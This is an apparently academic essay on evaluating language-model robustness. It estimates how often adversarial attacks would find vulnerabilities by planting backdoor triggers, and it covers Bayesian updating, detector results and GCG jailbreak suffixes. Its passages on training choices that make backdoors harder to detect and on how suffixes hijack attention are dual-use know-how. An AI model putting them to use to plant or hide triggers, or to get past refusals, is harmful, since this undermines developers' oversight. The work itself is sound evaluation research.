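*Language-Switching Triggers* partly avoids the problem by studying a harmless backdoor. Its model had learned during its original training to switch from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. A harmless target should do less damage, but safety training doesn't discourage French as it does forbidden replies, so a trigger for French may be easier to recover than one for a forbidden reply.

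### How the binarization test guarantees a solution

Zimmermann and colleagues give the most detailed design for a planted test, including the number of points they sampled. They call it the binarization test because it turns an image classifier into one with only two classes.

An image classifier can be split into a feature extractor $f^*$, which turns the image into a list of numbers, and a readout, which turns these numbers into a class. The robustness claim is that every image within a distance $\epsilon$ of a clean image $x_c$ gets the same class as $x_c$. For most of the defences tested, $\epsilon$ limited the change in each colour value to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

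For each clean image, the evaluator draws random points inside the permitted region, stopping a little short of its edge, and one or more points exactly on the edge. The unchanged feature extractor processes all of them. The evaluator then trains a new linear readout $g$ to give label 0 to the clean image and the inside points, and label 1 to the edge points. The modified classifier is

$$h(x) = g(f^*(x))$$

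If $g$ labels every training point correctly, the clean image gets label 0 and each edge point gets label 1. Each edge point is within the permitted distance, so it is an adversarial example for $h$. If no readout can separate the points, the evaluator skips the image.

Keeping the feature extractor matters because it preserves whatever the defence does there to mislead the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescaled the new readout so that its outputs covered the same range as the old readout's, because very large or very small outputs can make weak attacks fail. They ran each original attack on 512 images, and its test score was the share on which it succeeded.

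Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, as a filter in front of a chat model might. To test an attack on these defences, the evaluator plants only edge points that the detector accepts. An attack that doesn't account for the detector could still pass this test if the detector rarely rejects anything, so Zimmermann and colleagues also require the attack to pass an inverted test, in which it must find an adversarial image that the detector rejects.

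### Settings that make the test harder or easier

The random baseline in this design is the random attack success rate. The evaluator draws about as many random points from the permitted region as the attack makes queries, and records how often at least one gets label 1. Zimmermann and colleagues drew 200 points from inside the region and 200 from its corners, because including the corners made random guessing much more successful. Leaving out the corners would have made the test look harder than it was.

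The evaluator can make the test harder by adding inside points, because the readout then learns to give label 0 to more of the region. Moving the boundary between the two labels closer to the planted point also makes it harder, because it leaves a smaller area for the attack to hit. The test gets easier with more edge points, which add solutions, or with a wider gap between the inside points and the edge. For nearly all the defences, Zimmermann and colleagues used 999 inside points and one edge point, and put the boundary almost at the planted point. For one defence, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time even with 9,999 inside points.

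A language-model test has similar settings. A longer trigger is harder to find, and planting several triggers for one target makes the search easier. Training the model to ignore near copies of the trigger leaves fewer strings that work, which has roughly the same effect as adding inside points.

Difficulty also determines whether the test can distinguish between attacks. Zimmermann and colleagues compared three attacks that had reduced one defence's accuracy to 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As they moved the boundary closer to the planted point, the two weaker attacks' scores fell, while the strongest attack's score stayed at 100%.

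### Why the tuning rule gives a pass or a fail

Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest settings and easing them until the attack succeeds almost every time. An attack that never reaches that rate fails the test. Otherwise, the evaluator compares its success rate with the random attack success rate at the same settings, and the attack passes only if its rate is much higher. They recommend this order because they consider overestimating an attack more dangerous than underestimating it.

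This is a reasonable way to look for broken attacks, but the final score isn't an estimate of recall. The evaluator stops easing the test when the score gets close to 100%, so every attack that passes has a score close to 100%. Suppose two attacks both recover 95% of two-token triggers, but one recovers 60% of five-token triggers and the other only 10%. An evaluator who starts with five tokens and eases the test to two will report 95% for both.

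The scores Zimmermann and colleagues published are closer to recall than their rule suggests, because they mostly used the same settings for every defence and counted 95% as a pass. A score of 4% estimates how often that attack finds a solution planted in that way, but only at those settings.

To estimate planted recall, an evaluator has to choose the difficulty before seeing how the attack performs, then keep it regardless of the result. If there is no good reason to prefer one level, it is better to report the recovery rate at every level, alongside the random baseline. Carlini and colleagues' results cover part of this range, with ARCA's pass rate rising from 11.1% to 30.6% as they allowed more tokens. The evaluator still has to decide which level best matches natural adversarial prompts, but readers can see how much depends on that choice.

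### How the training of a backdoor affects detection

Difficulty also depends on how the evaluator trains the backdoor into the model. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) planted the same backdoors with three levels of training. Their models were all text classifiers, and the backdoors made them give a chosen label.

In moderate training, the usual setting, 3% of the training examples contained the trigger, and training stopped once the backdoor worked 70% of the time. Conservative training used the same stopping rule, but 0.5% of the examples contained the trigger. It also halved the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. Aggressive training put the trigger in 3% of the examples, used five times the moderate learning rate, and continued for 200 passes through the data.

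They then ran three detectors. DBS and PICCOLO use gradients to search for a trigger, then use the result to classify the model as backdoored or clean. The third, a meta classifier, learns from other models which patterns in the weights suggest a backdoor, without searching for a trigger. The table gives the share of backdoored models that each detector caught in some of their experiments.

| Model | Detector | Moderate | Conservative | Aggressive |
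|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electra-Base | PICCOLO | 100% | 22% | 20% |
| Electra-Base | DBS | 55% | 17% | 48% |
| RoBERTa-Large | PICCOLO | 62% | 37% | 57% |
| RoBERTa-Large | DBS | 44% | 21% | 47% |
| RoBERTa-Large | Meta classifier | 100% | 89% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Meta classifier | 77% | 17% | 7% |

In the main experiments, which used a smaller version of RoBERTa, both conservative and aggressive training made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger type and detector. Weak backdoors don't explain the lower detection rates. On Electra-Base, the conservative backdoor worked 96% of the time and the aggressive one 100%, yet the detector PICCOLO missed about four in five of each.

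Yan and colleagues examined the search landscape around one trigger to find out why. In the conservatively trained model, gradients still led towards the trigger, but the model's response to it was so weak that a detector might not recognise it as a backdoor. In the aggressively trained model, only the exact trigger worked, and the area around it gave the search almost no direction. On one dataset, however, DBS caught backdoors at every level of training when the trigger was a single rare word, probably because such a trigger is easy to find.

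These experiments measure whether a detector flags a poisoned model, which is easier than recovering the trigger. But DBS and PICCOLO depend on a gradient search much like those used to find adversarial prompts, so recovery rates probably vary in the same way.

Recovery rates also varied with how models had learned the hidden behaviour. The best tool in *AuditBench* identified it in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on two groups of models that had learned it from documents describing it. The tool's overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on models that had learned the same behaviours from example conversations. The strength of the trigger at test time matters too. When Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reduced it to 0.7 of its training value in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, the backdoor still worked 91.62% of the time, but a detector's score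 fell from 0.96 to 0.62, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

An attack's planted recall therefore depends on how the triggers were planted, and an evaluator who uses only the default settings measures it for only one planting method. In the experiments of Yan and colleagues, the default was often the easiest setting, so the resulting rate may well be too high for backdoors planted in other ways. Evaluators should plant the same triggers in several ways and report a separate rate for each, because an average would hide a method whose triggers the attack almost never recovers.

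### What to report with a recovery rate

A reader can use a recovery rate only if the report states:

- the robustness claim, and the attack's access, token limit, position in the prompt, number of runs and budget;
- how many triggers the evaluator planted, what they looked like, and how the evaluator trained them in;
- how often each trigger fired, and how many the evaluator removed before the attack ran;
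- how the evaluator checked that triggers reached the model and that a user could type the recovered strings;
- what the people who tuned the attack knew about the triggers;
- the definition of a recovery, with the number of recoveries and the number of triggers for each way of planting;
- the success rates of random guessing with the same budget and of the attack on an unplanted copy;
- whether the evaluator fixed the difficulty in advance, and if not, the results at every level tried.

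## From a recovery count to a revised robustness claim

The recovery rate determines how strongly the original attack's failure supports the claim that the model is robust. An attack that finds nearly every working input would rarely fail on a vulnerable model, so its failure is strong evidence of robustness. An attack that finds few of them usually fails whether or not the model is vulnerable. The difference can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence.

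### The update for one forbidden behaviour

For one forbidden behaviour and one set of limits on the input, the evaluator has a prior probability $p$, set before the attack runs, that a working input exists. The attack has recall $r$, the probability that it finds a working input if there is one.

Suppose $p$ is 0.8 and $r$ is 0.5, and imagine 1,000 models in this position. About 800 are vulnerable, and the attack breaks 400 of them. It fails on the other 400 and on all 200 robust models. Of the 600 models on which it fails, 400 are vulnerable, so the failure lowers the probability of vulnerability from 0.80 to 0.67. In general,

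$$P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{attack failed}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + 1 - p}$$

The numerator is the probability that the model is vulnerable and the attack misses the vulnerability. The remaining term, $1-p$, is the probability that the model is robust, in which case the attack always fails.

Software engineers have used the same reasoning for decades. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, derived an equivalent formula for the probability that a program has no faults after it passes all its tests. Their formula replaces recall with testability, the probability that a test exposes a fault if the program has one.

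The table gives the probability of vulnerability after a failed attack, for three priors.

| Recall | Prior 0.8 | Prior 0.5 | Prior 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

A failed attack multiplies the odds of vulnerability by the miss rate, $1-r$, so the odds change most when recall is close to 1. A prior of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. A recall of 0.11, close to ARCA's 11.1% pass rate on the hardest known-solution tasks, barely changes them. A recall of 0.9 divides them by 10, and a recall of 0.99 divides them by 100.

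The formula needs natural recall, which nobody can measure directly. All the figures below use planted recall in its place, so they depend on the transfer assumption.

### An invented example with 40 planted triggers

Suppose an evaluator plants 40 triggers, reruns the failed attack with the same settings, and recovers 6 of them. The recovery rate is 15%, but another 40 triggers of the same kind might have given 10% or 20%. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests.

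The textbook interval is the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors, which gives 4% to 26% here. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this method for large samples, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that it performs poorly on small ones. Even with 100 questions, the method's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time in the paper's simulations. If an attack recovers all of its triggers or none, the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the true rate were known exactly.

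Bootstrapping, which resamples the results many times, doesn't fix this. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found in simulations that 95% bootstrap intervals for yes-or-no outcomes contained the true rate only 69% of the time with 15 samples and 80% with 30. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, contained the true rate 96% of the time at both sample sizes.

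For 6 recoveries out of 40, the Wilson interval runs from about 7% to 29%. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which is slightly wider because it guarantees at least 95% coverage, runs from about 6% to 30%. Either is suitable for a report, and the free software library SciPy calculates both.

To update the robustness claim, the evaluator needs a single miss rate. One way to get it is to start from a uniform prior, which treats every recall from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the planted test. After $k$ recoveries from $n$ triggers, the expected miss rate is then

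$$\frac{n-k+1}{n+2} = \frac{40-6+1}{40+2} = \frac{35}{42} \approx 0.83$$

Using this average is exact for one failed attack, because the probability of a miss is the average of $1-r$ over the possible values of $r$. The probability of vulnerability falls only from a prior of 0.80 to 0.77. An evaluator who skipped the planted test and assumed a recall of 0.95 would have arrived at 0.17.

The uncertainty about recall matters little here, because a recall of 6% would give 0.79 and a recall of 30% would give 0.74. Planting hundreds more triggers would not make the claim hold, so the evaluator would do better to use the time to develop a stronger attack.

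Sample size matters much more when the score is high. If the attack recovers 5 triggers out of 5, the Clopper-Pearson interval for recall runs from 48% to 100%, and the uniform prior gives an expected miss rate of 1/7, which leaves the probability of vulnerability at 0.36. Taking recall to be 100% would reduce that probability to zero. With 40 recoveries out of 40, the probability would be 0.09, and getting it down to 0.05 would take 74 out of 74.

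With so few triggers, the choice of prior on recall also affects the result. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. It lowers the result for 5 out of 5 from 0.36 to 0.25, while the result for 6 out of 40 stays at 0.77. An evaluator with only five triggers should therefore report the results under both priors, or plant more triggers.

### What follows from recovering nothing

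If recall is zero, the formula returns the prior. The attack would fail on a vulnerable model and a robust one alike, so its failure doesn't help tell them apart. A test can't establish that recall is exactly zero. With 0 recoveries out of 40, the interval still reaches about 9%, but the probability of vulnerability moves only from 0.800 to 0.796.

Recovering none of the planted triggers is therefore no evidence that the model is vulnerable. It can look like such evidence to a reader who assumed a recall of 0.95 and, after the attack failed, lowered the probability that the model is vulnerable to 0.17. On learning that the attack recovers nothing, that reader has to go back to 0.80, but the increase only reverses a reduction that the failed attack never justified.

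The conclusion then depends on the prior. A reader who starts with a 0.8 probability of vulnerability still thinks the model is probably vulnerable, and one who starts at 0.1 still thinks it is probably robust. To bring that probability down to 0.05, the reader who starts at 0.1 needs an attack with about 53% recall, while the reader who starts at 0.8 needs nearly 99%.

Reporting a confidence level hides this dependence. Bertolino and Strigini give an example with 10,000 programs, of which only 200 are free of faults. Each faulty program has a 5% chance of passing the tests, so an engineer might claim "95% confidence" in any program that passes. But about 490 of the 9,800 faulty programs pass along with the 200 good ones, so the probability that a passing program is free of faults is 200 out of 690, or 0.29.

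The prior probability that a robustness claim is false should come from what happened to similar claims. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 published defences they attacked, which supports a high prior for a new defence of the same kind. The prior should be higher still for broad claims about chat models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted an attempt as a success only if at least four of five judges agreed. Even so, the two attack methods it used on all three of its models succeeded in 2.72% of attempts on Fable 5, 5.76% on Opus 4.8 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1. For a claim that a model of this type never gives a harmful answer, the prior is close to 1. It should be lower for a claim about one list of words and 30 tokens of user text, although it is hard to say how much lower.

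Zimmermann and colleagues argue that we should assume by default that any new defence isn't robust. Readers who disagree can still use the same planted test, provided the report gives the recovery count and not only a final probability.

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have a more cautious method for when nobody can justify a single prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, take a collection of priors and calculate the worst conclusion that any of them gives. For a robustness claim, this means using the highest prior that a reasonable critic would hold. At a recall of 0.9, priors from 0.1 to 0.8 give final probabilities from 0.01 to 0.29, so the cautious evaluator reports 0.29.

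### Forty triggers in one model

The intervals above treat the 40 triggers as 40 independent trials. If the evaluator planted all of them in one model, they share its weights, its training run and probably a style. Anything about that model that helps or hinders the attack affects all 40 at once, so the intervals are too narrow.

Suppose instead that the evaluator planted ten triggers in each of four models, and that all six recoveries came from one model. The attack works fairly well on that model and seems not to work on the other three. A standard adjustment for grouped data more than doubles the standard error, from 5.6 to 13 percentage points, and the interval runs from below zero to about 40%. If the recoveries had been spread evenly, with one or two in each model, the adjustment would not have increased the standard error.

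With only four groups, even the adjusted interval is unreliable. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions, such as several about the same passage of text, and found that the adjusted intervals were still too narrow when there was little data. The only method that worked at every sample size was a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate and estimated how much the rates varied. They provide code for this model, which an evaluator can use by treating each planted model as a group.

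If all 40 triggers are in one model, the data contain no information about how recall varies between models, and no statistical method can recover it. It is better to spread a fixed number of triggers over many models, even though this requires more training.

The same problem arises when evaluators count attempts. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* divides successes by attempts, so a harmful request that the attackers disguised in several ways counts several times. A thousand attempts based on 100 requests provide less information than a thousand attempts that each use a different request.

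### Repeated runs and blind spots

Evaluators often run an attack several times. How much more convincing ten failures are than one depends on why the attack fails. If it makes random choices and was unlucky, another run may succeed. But an attack can also have a blind spot, a class of inputs that it can't find however often it runs. For example, an attack that writes only suffixes can't find prefixes.

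If a share $b$ of vulnerabilities lies in the blind spot and each run finds any other vulnerability with probability $q$, the probability that $n$ runs all miss is

$$b + (1-b)(1-q)^n$$

Suppose the blind spot covers 30% of vulnerabilities and each run finds half of the rest, so a single run has a recall of 35%. An evaluator who knows only this figure might treat ten runs as independent and raise 0.65 to the tenth power. The table compares this calculation with one that accounts for the blind spot, both starting from a prior of 0.8.

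| Failed runs | Chance of missing, with the blind spot | Chance of missing, if independent | P(vulnerable), with the blind spot | P(vulnerable), if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.013 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

After ten failed runs, an evaluator who assumes the runs are independent thinks the model is almost certainly robust, but the model is still slightly more likely than not to be vulnerable. Further runs won't change this, because the chance of missing a trigger can't fall below 0.30.

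The evaluator can avoid assuming independence by treating all ten runs as one attack and running it ten times on each planted trigger. A trigger counts as recovered if any of its ten runs finds it. In this example, planted recall for the ten-run attack would be about 70%, and putting 0.70 into the formula gives the correct 0.55.

The individual runs also show whether there is a blind spot. If there is one, about 12 of the 40 triggers would never turn up in ten runs, and the attack would find each of the others about five times. If the runs were independent and every trigger equally hard to find, only one trigger in 74 would escape all ten runs, so the evaluator would expect at most one of the 40 to do so. This check only reveals blind spots that cover some of the planted triggers. If every planted trigger is a short English phrase, it can't show whether the attack would find a string of unrelated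 tokens.

Bertolino and Strigini point out that debugging removes the faults that the current tests expose most easily, so those tests become less likely to expose any that remain. Similarly, a developer who trains a model to refuse every prompt GCG found and then runs GCG again should expect lower recall than before. If the second run finds nothing, a recovery rate measured on planted triggers before the fix would overstate how strongly that result supports a claim of robustness.

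Changing the attack can find inputs that repeating it misses. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) compares two versions of an attack, one that chooses which candidate prompts to keep using a judge's score and one that uses a measure based on how the model is likely to continue its reply. Counting successes from either version raised coverage to 78.4% on Llama-3.1-8B and 51.7% on Qwen2.5-7B, because each version found prompts the other missed. An evaluator with enough compute for ten runs may learn more from running two different attacks five times each than from running one attack ten times.

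Even a small chance that test results are positively correlated can undo the benefit of a long series of tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study software that passes 100,000 tests without a failure. In one of their examples, where the software can't be free of faults, an assessor who assumes the tests are independent can be 99% confident that it fails less than about once in 21,000 uses. If the assessor allows a 0.35% probability that the results are positively correlated, the failure limit at the same confidence rises to one in ten uses.

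These limits are deliberately pessimistic, but the reasons for them are realistic. The test inputs may all have been easy, the program that generates them may never reach the inputs that cause failures, or the checker may overlook failures. Salako and Zhao conclude that an assessor needs other evidence to rule out these possibilities. Recovering planted triggers is such evidence, because it shows that the attack and its checker work on at least some inputs.

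### The search for Air France Flight 447

The search for Air France Flight 447 shows how to include the possibility that a search wasn't working. The plane crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, and searches that year and the next failed to find the wreckage. French investigators then asked a team of analysts to work out where it probably lay. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes their method. The analysts gave each possible location a prior probability, multiplied it by the chance that the earlier searches would have missed wreckage there, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. This is the formula for a failed attack, applied to many locations at once.

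Aircraft and ships had seen no debris for almost six days after the crash, which seemed unlikely if the search had been working properly. The team put the probability that the search had been ineffective, for reasons they didn't know, at 0.7. If $q$ was the chance that a working search would miss the debris, they used $0.7 + 0.3q$ as the overall chance of missing it, which has the same form as the blind-spot formula for a single run.

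They also had to judge whether two chances of detection were independent. The aircraft carried two underwater beacons, each with an 80% chance of surviving the crash, and ships nearby had a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one was 92%. If they always survived or failed together, it was 72%. The team gave more weight to the second case and used 77%.

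Searchers found the wreckage in April 2011, after a week of searching, in an area that ships had already covered while listening for the beacons. Tests on a recovered beacon suggest that neither beacon had ever transmitted. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) notes that searchers would never have found the aircraft if they had ruled out that area.

In hindsight, Stone and colleagues would have calculated a joint probability for where the wreckage was and whether the beacons worked. The failed search would then also have updated the probability that the beacons were broken, as *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) explains.

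An evaluator can do the same with an attack. Suppose planted recall is 0.95, but there is a 30% chance that the attack doesn't work at all on the original model, perhaps because natural adversarial prompts are nothing like the planted triggers. The chance of missing a vulnerability is then $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.05$, or about 0.34. After a failed attack, the probability of vulnerability falls from 0.80 to 0.57. Without the 30% chance that the attack doesn't work, it would have fallen to 0.17. The probability that the attack doesn't work on the original model rises from 0.30 to 0.64, so the evaluator should try a different attack next.

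### Whether a fixed attack has a probability of success

One objection to the formula is that a fixed attack on a fixed model either succeeds or fails, with no probability involved. With the same weights and random seed, GCG returns the same string every time, so a recall of 50% may seem meaningless.

Stone and colleagues faced the same difficulty, since they could not repeat the aircraft's crash many times and record where it fell. Their probabilities described what the analysts knew about one event. Recall can describe an evaluator's knowledge in the same way. The evaluator doesn't know which vulnerability the model has, if it has one, and a recall of 50% means the attack would find half of the vulnerabilities the model might have. Bertolino and Strigini similarly imagine drawing one program from all the programs a development team might have written. In a planted test, the evaluator actually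 makes such a draw by choosing triggers from a larger set, and the attack finds some and misses others.

The objection is correct about repetition. A completely fixed attack gives the same result every time, so repeating it finds nothing that the first run missed. If its recall is 35%, the chance that it misses a trigger is still 65% after ten runs.

It also shows a weakness in the estimate. Natural recall depends on which vulnerabilities the model might have, and nobody has a list of those to sample from, so the evaluator has to rely on the transfer assumption.

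### Errors by the judge of success

Another objection is that the formula assumes perfect knowledge of when an attack has succeeded. In practice, a second language model often judges whether a reply is harmful, and it may overlook a working input or count a harmless reply as a success.

Successes that the judge overlooks distort the update less than one might expect, provided the evaluator uses the same judge in the planted test as in the original attack. Suppose the attack produces a working string for 50% of the planted triggers and the judge recognises 80% of those. The recorded recovery rate is 40%, which is the right figure for the update because the original attack would also have been reported as a failure if it found nothing or the judge missed what it found. A reported failure then lowers the probability of vulnerability from 0.80 to 0.71. Correcting the rate to 50% would lower it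 to 0.67, which overstates robustness unless someone also rechecks the original attack's outputs with a better judge. Bertolino and Strigini include the checker's errors in their definition of testability for the same reason.

False alarms in the planted test inflate the recovery rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If an attack's true recovery rate were 15%, this judge would report about 39%. When the evaluator knows both of the judge's error rates, a formula from 1978 recovers the true rate:

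$$r = \frac{a + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Here $a$ is the reported rate, $s$ is the share of real successes the judge recognises, and $c$ is the share of failures it correctly rejects. In the example, the corrected rate is $(0.39 + 0.7 - 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 - 1) = 0.15$. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimates $s$ and $c$ from a sample with known true answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. If the denominator were 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the reported rate would become an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

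With 40 planted triggers, it is simpler to have a person check every reported recovery and delete the false ones. Checking matters most when an attack tries many prompts and is counted as successful if the judge accepts any of the replies. A judge that wrongly accepts 1% of harmless replies has a 99% chance of accepting at least one out of 500. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes this build-up of false positives as a realistic threat to evaluations.

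The judge must also perform as well on the original model as on the planted one. It may not, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that judges become less reliable when the attack or the model changes. The worst case is a planted test with a fixed target string, which a program can check without error, followed by an attack on the original model that relies on a poor judge. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns in AI agents that handle transactions. If the attack finds 90% of vulnerabilities but the judge detects only a fifth of those, the effective recall is 18%. The probability of vulnerability then falls from 0.80 to 0.77, as in the example with 6 recoveries out of 40, rather than to the 0.29 that the planted test alone would have suggested.

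A planted test can't reveal some errors in how an attack defines success. Zimmermann and colleagues found one evaluation in which the attack tried to change whatever label the image classifier had predicted, when it should have tried to move the classifier away from the correct label. If the classifier had already made a mistake, the attack sometimes corrected it, and the defence was credited with a right answer. The attack scored 100% on the planted test because the modified classifiers labelled every clean image correctly, which made the two aims the same. On the real defence, aiming away from the correct label sharply reduced the measured robustness.

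## Whether planted triggers resemble natural adversarial prompts

If an attack recovers 95% of planted triggers, its failure on a model strongly supports a robustness claim only if it would also find about 95% of natural vulnerabilities. This assumption matters more when planted recall is higher. If the prior probability of vulnerability is 0.8, a failed attack with a recall of 0.95 lowers it to 0.17. If recall on natural vulnerabilities is a tenth lower, at 0.855, the probability falls only to 0.37. When planted recall is 0.15, the same proportional cut changes the probability after a failed attack only from 0.773 to 0.776.

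Planted triggers and natural prompts can differ in origin, in what they do inside the model, in how easy they are to find, and in form. Some of these differences make planted recall an overestimate of natural recall, and others make it an underestimate.

### Triggers that nobody planted

A model can learn a trigger by accident. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, gives the example of a classifier for aerial photographs. Schools often have a soccer field and military bases rarely do, so the classifier may learn that a soccer field means a school. An army could then hide a base from the classifier by building a soccer field on it.

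Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 normally trained models, mostly image classifiers, for unplanted triggers of the same forms as those in 20 published backdoor attacks. Every model had at least one. In one image classifier, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels made the model give a chosen wrong label to 93.82% of 50,000 test images. The planted patch they compared it with covered about five times the area. In a model that rates film reviews, inserting the word "tomatoes" flipped the rating of 90% of the test reviews.

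This is good evidence that planted triggers have natural counterparts, but a search that finds one kind may not find the other. Tao and colleagues found 315 natural backdoors with their own detectors, while existing scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 in the same models. Anyone who had tested those scanners only on planted backdoors would probably have overestimated how many natural ones they could find. Part of the gap may exist because the new detectors covered a wider range of trigger forms.

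Reese and colleagues compared planted and natural triggers of the same form. Their models classified traffic signs, and some were poisoned with a backdoor that a small coloured shape on the sign would activate. The team searched clean and poisoned models for patches that changed the label, running each search five times from different random starting points. Excluding rediscovered planted triggers, the patches succeeded about equally often on both kinds of model. But they were less reliable than the planted triggers, which the designers had built to work almost every time. Reese and colleagues call the planted triggers "effectively a different class of attack."

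Those rediscoveries are some evidence that planted triggers resemble natural ones, because the same search could find both. Among patches that worked more than 80% of the time on signs with a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong label as that trigger, and most of them looked like it.

The two studies seem to disagree about which triggers are stronger, since the natural patch in the first was smaller than the planted one. The choice of models may explain this, because the developers of the traffic-sign classifiers had trained them, to varying degrees, to resist adversarial images. *Training with More Confidence* (2022) also gives a geometric reason to expect few strong natural triggers. A perfect trigger moves every input into a region where the model gives the same label, and the paper argues that such regions rarely arise in clean models.

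How alike planted and natural backdoors look also depends on the detector. According to *EX-RAY* (2021), up to 40% of the 552 clean models in one TrojAI round had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. Using each team's best detector, Reese and colleagues found that only 2 of 72 clean models in a test set from the same round were misclassified by at least half of the teams, so the better detectors had probably learned to tell natural backdoors from planted ones.

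Recall on planted triggers tends to overestimate recall on natural ones. An evaluator usually trains a planted trigger until it works on nearly every prompt, which gives the attack a clear signal to follow, whereas natural triggers are often weaker. Planting some triggers that work on only a few prompts would reduce this bias, provided the attack uses those prompts.

All of these studies used classifiers. Reese and colleagues note that very few researchers have studied natural trojans in large language models. For chat models, the closest evidence comes from experiments on how planted triggers and GCG suffixes act inside the model.

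### What a planted trigger does to the weights behind refusal

In their work on *ToxScreen*, Hughes and colleagues looked for an internal difference between planted triggers and other tokens that get past refusals. They started from a direction in the model's internal activations that tracks refusal. Let $B$ be how far the activations lie along this direction, which depends on the weights $\theta$ and the input $x$. They then measured how much a small change in the input alters the effect of the weights on $B$:

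$$\sigma_1(x) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta \, \partial x} \right\rVert$$

The derivative is a large matrix, and $\sigma_1$ is the most that it can stretch any vector of length 1. When a model refuses a harmful request, $B$ depends heavily on the weights responsible for refusal, so $\sigma_1$ is large. If a trigger makes the computation bypass those weights, $\sigma_1$ falls. The suppression ratio compares its value with a candidate token $c$ in the prompt to its value without one:

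$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x)}$$

In the poisoned models, many unplanted tokens produced the forbidden behaviour at least 30% of the time. Discarding every candidate with a ratio above 0.8 removed most of these false leads and kept nearly all the planted triggers. Hughes and colleagues conclude that backdoors work through a different mechanism from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals.

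The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The paper's method section sets the threshold at 0.70, but the results use 0.80 without explanation. If the researchers chose 0.80 after seeing the results, the separation looks clearer than it would on new models. Their plot also averages the planted triggers into one point per model size, which gives six points at most. The comparison tokens were single words and short phrases in poisoned models, whereas a robustness claim concerns any prompt on the original model.

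The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the Joe Biden backdoor, although nobody had planted them as triggers. They worked in the same way as a planted trigger, and their ratios were between 0.14 and 0.22, well below either threshold. This suggests that the measure detects the backdoor's mechanism and not whether someone chose the string.

The direction of the bias depends on what the attack looks for. An attack that uses the suppression ratio to choose candidates would find planted triggers and discard most of the natural ones, so its planted recall would be too high an estimate of its recall on natural triggers. GCG has the opposite bias when only exact recovery counts, because it found working suffixes in these models but never a planted trigger.

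### Why some GCG suffixes are stronger than others

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied natural adversarial prompts on Gemma 2, a Google chat model with 2 billion parameters that nobody had poisoned. They ran GCG 1,200 times, optimising each suffix for a single harmful request, and then tried the suffixes on 741 harmful requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%. They call the share of requests a suffix works on its universality.

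To find out what made the difference, they looked at attention, the step in which a model draws information from earlier tokens as it processes each new one. In 1,000 successful attacks, they blocked attention to the suffix from different parts of the text. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked it from the last few tokens before the reply, the markers that open the assistant's turn. They also copied the attention output at those markers from successful attacks into failed ones with the same request, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

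They next measured how much of the attention output at the final marker came from the suffix. If $y$ is the total output and $y_s$ is the part that comes from the suffix, the suffix's dominance is

$$D = \frac{\langle y_s, y \rangle}{\lVert y \rVert^2}$$

The contributions of all the tokens add up to 1, so a suffix with a dominance near 1 supplies almost everything the model uses at that point. GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other text in the same position, including human-written jailbreak instructions. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between dominance and universality was 0.55 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.62) at the layer where the relationship was strongest. Squaring the correlation shows that dominance accounts for about 30% of the variation in the suffixes' universality ranks.

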